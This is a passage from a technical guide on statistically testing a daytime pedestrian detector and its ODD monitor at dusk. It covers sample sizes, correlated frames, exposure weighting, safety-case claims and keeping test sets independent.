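The team has to choose a column before the test. If it plans for no failures, gets one and then keeps testing until the numbers fit the next column, a bad system gets a second chance to pass. The 3,000 pedestrians in the bottom row would take about 176 hours to film at the NightSteps rate of 17 usable pedestrians an hour.

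A miss rate of zero on a dataset shows only that the detector found every relevant pedestrian in that dataset. For new pedestrians, the upper limit on the miss rate is at best the one given by the rule of three, and it is higher if the same images were used to choose the detector's confidence threshold. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) overstates what a zero shows. It picks the threshold with the lowest miss rate for pedestrians in the foreground and concludes that, if this rate is zero on a given dataset, one can ensure that the detector finds every safety-critical pedestrian.

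A test sized by the rule of three is also likely to reject a good system. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the true rate is half that. The chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a failure is only about 22%. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula that limits both kinds of wrong verdict:

n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

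Here p₀ is the limit and p is the rate the developer expects. α is the chance of rejecting a system whose true rate is p, and β is the chance of accepting one whose true rate is p₀. The z values come from the normal distribution, and z is 1.645 for a 5% chance of error. If α and β are both 5%, the limit is 0.1% and the expected rate is 0.05%, the test needs about 31,500 encounters.

A test needs even more cases when there are requirements for particular groups. In an example from Wiesbrock, a system may miss at most one person in 10⁸. It misses people with dark skin at twice that rate and people with light skin at a hundredth of it, so its average rate is within the limit. He argues that the test must establish the rate for each group. If only 30 of the 300 pedestrians wore work clothes and the system failed on none of them, its true failure rate for that group could still be nearly 10%.

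### Why 15,000 frames are not 15,000 tests

The team should count encounters, not images, when it uses the rule of three. If each encounter fills 50 frames, the team has 15,000 images, but neighbouring frames show the same person in the same coat against the same background. A detector that misses the person in one frame will probably miss them in the next.

Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per encounter, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same encounter. The effective sample size equals the number of frames if ρ is 0 and the number of encounters if ρ is 1. With 15,000 frames, 50 per encounter, and ρ = 0.5, it is 15,000/(1 + 49 × 0.5), or about 590. With no missed frames, the upper bound on the miss rate per frame is then about 0.5%, compared with 0.02%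 if all 15,000 frames were independent.

The pass criteria apply to whole encounters in any case, so the 300 encounters remain the basis for judging them.

Encounters can be correlated as well. If the team had recorded all 300 on ten evenings, 30 per evening, a correlation of 0.1 between encounters on the same evening would make them only as informative as about 77 independent encounters.

*The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for perception, links errors in single frames to a driving failure by calculating the probability that a detector goes wrong in at least 14 of as many as 55 frames. The result can depend heavily on its assumption that the errors are independent. With an error rate of 10% per frame, the probability is 0.08%, but it would be 10% if each error lasted for a whole encounter.

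### From the test set to the road

The 2% rate of unflagged misses per encounter depends on the mix of encounters the team chose for this set. A third of them faced a bright sky. If one in ten did on real roads, the rate would be 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5%, or just under 1%. If half did, it would be 2.75%.

Some test sets are hard by design. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) propose adding test data that expose weaknesses, and they take a drop in measured performance as a sign that the new data are useful. Such a set is good for finding faults, but its failure rate depends on how hard the testers searched for them. Sahu and Carlan also note that results from test datasets are difficult to extrapolate to the whole operational domain.

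To estimate the risk on the road, the team needs two more quantities:

unflagged misses per hour of driving = share of driving time in the band × encounters per hour in the band × unflagged misses per encounter

Suppose that, if no flag ended the drive, the function would operate between 1,000 and 2,000 lx for 2 of every 1,000 driving hours and encounter three pedestrians in its path in each of those 2 hours. An unflagged miss rate of 2% per encounter then gives 0.12 unflagged misses per 1,000 driving hours, and the upper bound of 3.9% gives 0.23. The team repeats the calculation for each band and adds the results.

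Only the last factor comes from the test set. The first depends on where and when people drive, and the second on how many pedestrians are out at that hour. The team can't estimate either from three hundred dusk encounters collected in a month, because it deliberately looked for them.

If the team takes the first factor, the hours, from cars whose monitor was working, the flags have already removed most of the time in the band, so multiplying by 2% would count the monitor's benefit twice. The right multiplier for unflagged hours is the miss rate in unflagged encounters, which is 6 in 30, or 20%. In the example, a tenth of the two hours is unflagged, and 0.2 × 3 × 20% again gives 0.12.

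*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) also takes the factors from different sources. Designed experiments can supply the perception system's failure rate, while public data from the area covered by the ODD supply the number of obstacles per kilometre. The paper recommends one-sided confidence bounds for such estimates. If the team multiplies two 95% bounds, it can be at least 90% confident in the product.

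A confidence bound accounts only for the error from a limited sample. *The missing link* uses the share of crowded scenes in the KITTI test dataset to estimate how often such scenes occur, and adds a 99% confidence interval. KITTI consists of daytime drives in and around Karlsruhe, so no interval calculated from it would account for the difference between those streets and a city centre at dusk.

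### Working back from a safety target

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the relation between benchmark metrics and failures per demand in operation (each encounter would be one demand) as an open technical issue. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives a requirement on the model from a tolerable failure rate, as Hawkins does for stop signs.

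Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety analysis allows 4 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per flight. An aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, so he halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. The camera supplies 12 images during the approach, and the software confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six. If the images are independent, a miss rate of 12.4% per image exactly meets the target, and Pai sets the requirement at 10%. He uses Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, to calculate that estimating the miss rate closely enough takes 26,393 independent samples.

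Pai acknowledges that images from one approach are correlated, and argues that the independent model is good enough for writing the requirement but not for verifying it. At a 10% miss rate per image, independence gives about 5 missed signs in 100,000. If the detector instead missed one sign in ten on every image of that sign, it would still meet the 10% requirement, but its miss rate per sign would be 500 times the target. Pai keeps the target per sign as a separate requirement. By the rule of three, showing directly that the detector meets it would take about 15,000 approaches without a failure.

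The derivation depends on three further assumptions that suit a system working inside its ODD. The camera captures the scene faithfully, only images from inside the ODD reach the detector, and the miss rate stays constant because the mix of images does. None of them holds for a daytime function at nightfall, because the camera loses detail, the images come from outside the ODD by definition, and the miss rate changes as the light fades.

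A developer can still follow the same steps in order, from a tolerable number of unflagged misses per hour to a limit per encounter in each band, but the figures of 10% per image and 26,393 samples do not apply.

### Modelling how often conditions occur

Wiesbrock's main proposal concerns the missing exposure figures. In his example, two testers measure accuracies of 94% and 86% for the same cat-and-dog classifier because their test sets contain different proportions of cats and dogs.

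For an ODD, he combines an ontology, a structured list of the things and conditions that can occur, with a probability for each combination. Nobody could write down all those probabilities by hand. The developer instead specifies how common each condition is by itself and describes how conditions depend on one another, for example that snow requires cold. An algorithm then completes the model as a Bayesian network, which stores the probability of each condition given those it depends on. Testers can draw random test cases from the model, or reweight results they already have. Each result then gets the weight

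probability of its class in the model / share of its class in the test set.

The developer should keep dividing classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one. For the dusk encounters, that would mean separating those that face a bright sky from the rest.

The evidence for the method is still thin. Wiesbrock works through a railway example with tracks, signals, weather and crossing roads, and reports that the AI-LOK research project used a rudimentary model of this kind to prepare tests of a rail detector. He says the next step is a thorough trial on a concrete AI system. He also notes that reweighting changes the statistical significance of the results, so the team has to recalculate its confidence bounds.

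Out-of-ODD data raise a more basic problem, because the reweighting works only if every class in the test set can occur in the model. In a model of the daytime ODD, light of 1,500 lx has a probability of zero, so all 300 encounters would get a weight of zero and the six failures would disappear from the result. The team would need a model of the target operational domain, which includes dusk. The team could then restrict that model to 1,000–2,000 lx, as Wiesbrock does for particular groups of people, and reweight the encounters within that range.

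Such a model could estimate how often dusk falls on a busy street, but not how often the function is still switched on then, which depends on the drivers and the monitor. Fleet records can supply that figure if the cars log the measured light continuously. If the cars log it only when the monitor raises a flag, the records will omit the hours when an unflagged miss can happen.

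## Use the results to revise the boundary and the safety argument

A detector can miss a pedestrian at dusk for several reasons, and each needs a different fix. The team can usually find the reason in its own records of the miss rate in each range of light levels, the monitor's flags, and whether a person was labeled as visible in the test image.

| Result | Decision | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The detector fails its requirement inside the ODD | Tighten the ODD | Hours of service |
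| The detector meets its requirement inside the ODD but fails just past the limit | Add a margin between the limit and the point of failure | Hours of service, usually fewer |
| The monitor flags the exit too late or not at all | Improve the monitor | Possibly more false alarms by day |
| The camera recorded no visible trace of the missed pedestrians | Add a sensor | Hardware, calibration and new test data |
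| Annotators can see the pedestrians, but the detector misses them | Retrain the detector | New labelled images and a repeat of the tests |

### What each change costs

One of the invented detectors described earlier missed 7% of pedestrians between 2,000 and 4,000 lx, but its requirement allowed only 5%. Raising the ODD's lower limit to 4,000 lx would exclude that band. On a clear day, this would remove very roughly 15 minutes of driving each morning and evening. Under heavy cloud, the light can stay below 4,000 lx even at noon, so the function might be unavailable all day.

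Limiting driverless trucks to daylight can halve the number of runs each truck makes. According to Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Begins Nighttime Driverless Truck Runs Between Dallas and Houston*, the trucking company Aurora started in Texas in April 2025 with one driverless truck, which made two runs a day in daylight. Once Aurora added night driving, three trucks could make 12 runs a day, or four each. Aurora also says that bad weather constrained its driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025.

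The margin needed depends on how fast conditions change. Suppose the team is confident that a detector meets its requirement down to 900 lx. At dusk the light falls by at most 3% during a 12-second takeover, so the monitor must raise its flag before the light drops below about 930 lx. If the light sensor can read 10% too high, the limit must be at least 1,020 lx. A limit of 2,000 lx leaves room for darker patches ahead, such as a road under trees. At a tunnel entrance the light falls too fast for a margin in lux to help, so the car needs a margin in metres, such as an early takeover request triggered by the map.

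The team can improve the monitor with less loss of service if it can remove a specific cause of failure. In the test with 300 dusk encounters, a bright sky caused most of the monitor's failures to flag a miss. An upward-facing light sensor might fix this. A stricter alarm threshold could also catch some of these cases, but it would raise more false alarms. If false alarms rose from one every 50 hours to one every 5, and each interrupted automated driving for 15 minutes, the lost service would rise from 0.5% to 5%.

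The choice between a new sensor and retraining depends on what the camera recorded. In an earlier example, the detector missed 28 pedestrians, and annotators could see only eight of them in the images. Retraining is a reasonable remedy for those eight, but probably not for the other 20. Abrecht and colleagues note that a system with only one type of sensor may not be able to learn some inherently hard cases. A lidar could help, though the developer may be unable to fit one to cars it has already sold.

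Retraining needs no new hardware, but it can make the detector worse in other conditions. For example, Abrecht and colleagues note that training on deliberately manipulated images can reduce performance on ordinary ones. After training on dark images, the team must therefore repeat the daytime tests as well.

### Why good results do not extend the domain

Even if the detector finds every pedestrian between 1,000 and 2,000 lx, that result alone doesn't justify lowering the ODD's limit to 1,000 lx. The team designed the test to examine brief exits from the ODD, perhaps only on dry roads and a few streets. Inside the ODD, the function has to cope with all the conditions the ODD allows, for as long as the drive lasts.

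SMIRK is an example of how much work it takes to extend an ODD. Borg and colleagues required data that covered the full range of environmental factors in the ODD, every type of pedestrian, and distances from 10 to 100 metres. To cover dusk to the same standard, they would have to repeat their 4,928 pedestrian scenarios for each new band of light and then test the whole system. They would also have to change their automated data checks, which compare the colours of new images with those of the daytime images to determine whether the new images match the ODD.

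Aurora collected evidence on night driving before it removed the safety operators from its night-time runs. *The road never sleeps* (2025) reports more than 3,000 night-time loads over 700,000 commercial miles since the start of 2023, all with operators on board. Engineers also used simulation to recreate collisions of human-driven heavy trucks on the Dallas–Houston route, varying details such as the time of day, distance and speed. The company says the trucks' lidar can detect objects more than 450 metres away. This is the right kind of evidence for extending the domain to night driving, but the account contains no miss rates or failure counts, so outsiders cannot check whether Aurora held night driving to its daytime standard.

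A developer also has to decide how much the old daytime evidence counts under the new conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes current practice as often "all-or-nothing", with developers either reusing all the earlier evidence or discarding it. Reusing everything can lead to overconfident claims, while discarding everything adds expensive testing. The paper proposes an approach between the two, based on conservative Bayesian inference.

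In a simple version of that method, assessors state a limited belief, for example that they are 90% confident the failure rate is at most 0.1%. They then assume the least favourable distribution of failure rates that fits this belief and update it with new results. To become 95% confident that the rate at dusk is at most 1%, the developer would need 83 encounters without a failure, instead of the 299 needed without any prior belief. If the assessors started with 70% confidence, the developer would need 232. This reduction depends on whether the initial confidence is justified, and a good record at noon is weak support for it if darkness makes the detector fail.

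### When poor results count against the domain

SMIRK also shows that a detector can fail badly outside its domain without undermining the safety claim inside it. Borg and colleagues set SMIRK's ODD limit for detecting objects at 80 metres. Beyond that distance, the detector and monitor together missed 24% of the children in the verification images, compared with 0.2% (45 of 21,732) between 50 and 80 metres. SMIRK brakes only when a collision is less than four seconds away, which is 78 metres at its top speed of 70 km/h. The distant misses therefore didn't affect the in-domain claim, and the researchers recorded the problem in a log of erroneous behaviour.

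The conclusion would be different if misses had exceeded the requirement at 70 metres. Likewise, a miss rate of 7% at 3,000 lx, where the requirement allows 5%, contradicts the claim that the daytime detector meets its requirement throughout the ODD. A miss rate of 70% on unlit roads does not show that the detector is unsafe at noon.

### What to claim in the safety case

Gauerhof writes in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* that a safety case should show that the remaining risk is acceptable, that the function has the properties safety requires, and that the developer has adequately reduced the causes of failure. A good benchmark rank is not enough, because even the top-ranked detector may not be good enough to be safe. A detector with a lower average score may be safe if it meets its requirements.

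For the daytime function, one branch of the safety case could claim that the car responds safely when daylight ends. Tests of the detector and monitor support one part of that claim, and track runs or closed-loop simulations support another. The ODD, the camera and the software versions belong in the stated context. If the team had recorded its 300 dusk encounters in dry weather, it could support this claim:

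> In at most 3.9% of encounters with a pedestrian in the car's path, the detector misses the pedestrian and the monitor raises no flag in time. This bound holds with 95% confidence for detector version 7, monitor version 3 and the production camera, at 50 km/h in dry weather and light of 1,000 to 2,000 lx, in encounters like those in the test set.

The claim can be true without being sufficient, because 3.9% may exceed the developer's limit.

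An overclaim based on the same results would be: "The function responds safely whenever it leaves its ODD." It fails on the assumption that results for light also apply to other dimensions, because the test contained no fog, for example. Even if the developer restricted the sentence to darkness, it would need further assumptions:

- **Other cameras behave alike.** Abrecht and colleagues point out that a different camera, or different image processing, changes the distribution of the data the detector receives.
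- **Untested combinations cause no new failures.** Darkness combined with flashing emergency lights, as in *PaniCar*, is a counterexample.
- **A later model version has the same weaknesses.** Abrecht and colleagues warn that two trained networks can perform equally well by the measure used in training and still have completely different faults.

Gauerhof proposes explicit links between requirements, data, models and test results. A developer who replaces the camera can use these links to find every claim that depends on it, including claims that might otherwise still rest on tests with the old camera.

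### How a test set loses its value

Developers often improve a detector with what Abbaspour and colleagues call a data flywheel. Software flags wrong predictions during operation, annotators relabel the images, and engineers retrain and redeploy the model. This is a good way to remove faults, but if the flagged images come from the test set, the set no longer provides independent evidence. If the retrained detector finds the six pedestrians it had missed, it may only have learned those images. The same problem arises if engineers use the misses to choose a new threshold.

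Information can leak even if nobody trains on the test images. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of its system on the same 300 encounters, and every version has a true failure rate of 2%. If the versions failed independently, there would be a 71% chance that at least one showed two failures or fewer, instead of the expected six. Choosing that version would make a lucky result look like progress. Real versions share many faults, so the effect would be smaller. Abrecht and colleagues cite research suggesting that repeated evaluation can make the measured performance unreliable without necessarily leading teams to choose the wrong model.

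They recommend a held-back set that developers never receive. SMIRK used separate data for development, internal testing and verification, with different simulated people in each. A team testing a daytime function could let independent testers run the held-back set once per release and report only the counts for each band of light. If developers need to inspect the failures, those encounters can move to a regression set, which checks that old faults have not returned. The testers then need a new held-back set from different streets and evenings.

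Renewing the test set takes time. Aurora cleared four software releases within a year of its first driverless runs. A team with the same schedule and 300 new encounters per release would need 1,200 a year, or about 71 hours of filming at the NightSteps rate. Pedestrians directly in the car's path are rarer, so the filming would probably take longer. Even an unused set goes out of date as sensors age, fashions change and new kinds of vehicle appear. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, whose riders a detector would generally classify as pedestrians.

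What the team must retest depends on the change:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Tests inside and outside the ODD, tests of the monitor, and the vehicle's response |
| New detector threshold | Miss and false-alarm counts in every band, and the vehicle's response |
| New camera or image processing | All perception tests on new recordings, since the old images come from the old camera |
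| New monitor or alarm threshold | Flags, delays and false alarms, and the vehicle's response |

Camera changes create the most work for the test team, because it cannot simply rerun its old images. Staged scenes with surveyed positions are the easiest to record again. Hardware changes like these can come soon after an extension of the ODD. In July 2026, Lockridge (2026) reported in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* that Aurora was introducing trucks with new, lower-cost hardware, less than a year after it started driverless night runs.

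### Do a few chosen conditions give false confidence?

A developer who has tested light, rain and fog thoroughly may believe that the remaining risk is small, which is the false confidence Ryan and McDermid warn about. Abrecht and colleagues add that nobody can list all the relevant properties of the world, and that rare cases may be missing from the data. Gauerhof mentions a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot misclassified a crossing truck with a white tarpaulin. Tests based on darkness would not have revealed that fault.

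One response is to search for failures instead of testing a fixed list of scenarios. Borg and colleagues describe earlier work that did this with PeVi, the pedestrian detection system on which they based SMIRK's architecture. Researchers used NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that generates scenarios, keeps those that come closest to failure by several measures, then combines and alters them to produce the next generation. Fast approximate models reduced the number of full simulations. A later version added decision trees to describe the regions of the scenario space where failures clustered. For the daytime function, such a search might show that most misses occur on wet roads with the sun at a particular angle.

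However, a search algorithm can vary only the features that its simulator contains, so it will not find a failure caused by a truck with a white tarpaulin if nobody has modelled one. Recordings of varied real driving can include details that nobody thought to specify, which is why Abrecht and colleagues favour them over test tracks and synthetic data for this purpose. ISO 21448 requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to monitor vehicles in the field for new risks.

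Borg and colleagues tested SMIRK with a systematic grid of known conditions, which they consider "a necessary starting point" for a safety argument. They regard searches as a useful complement and planned to investigate them later. Starting with a grid is sensible for a daytime function, because its response to nightfall needs testing whatever searches find elsewhere. A grid can also reveal unexpected behavior, as SMIRK's did when the monitor rejected the construction worker.

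The criticism does justify reserving part of the test budget for broader searches and keeping claims about unknown conditions separate from the results of the lighting tests. If the team finds a new cause of misses inside the ODD through a search or a field report, it can restrict the ODD until it has fixed the fault.
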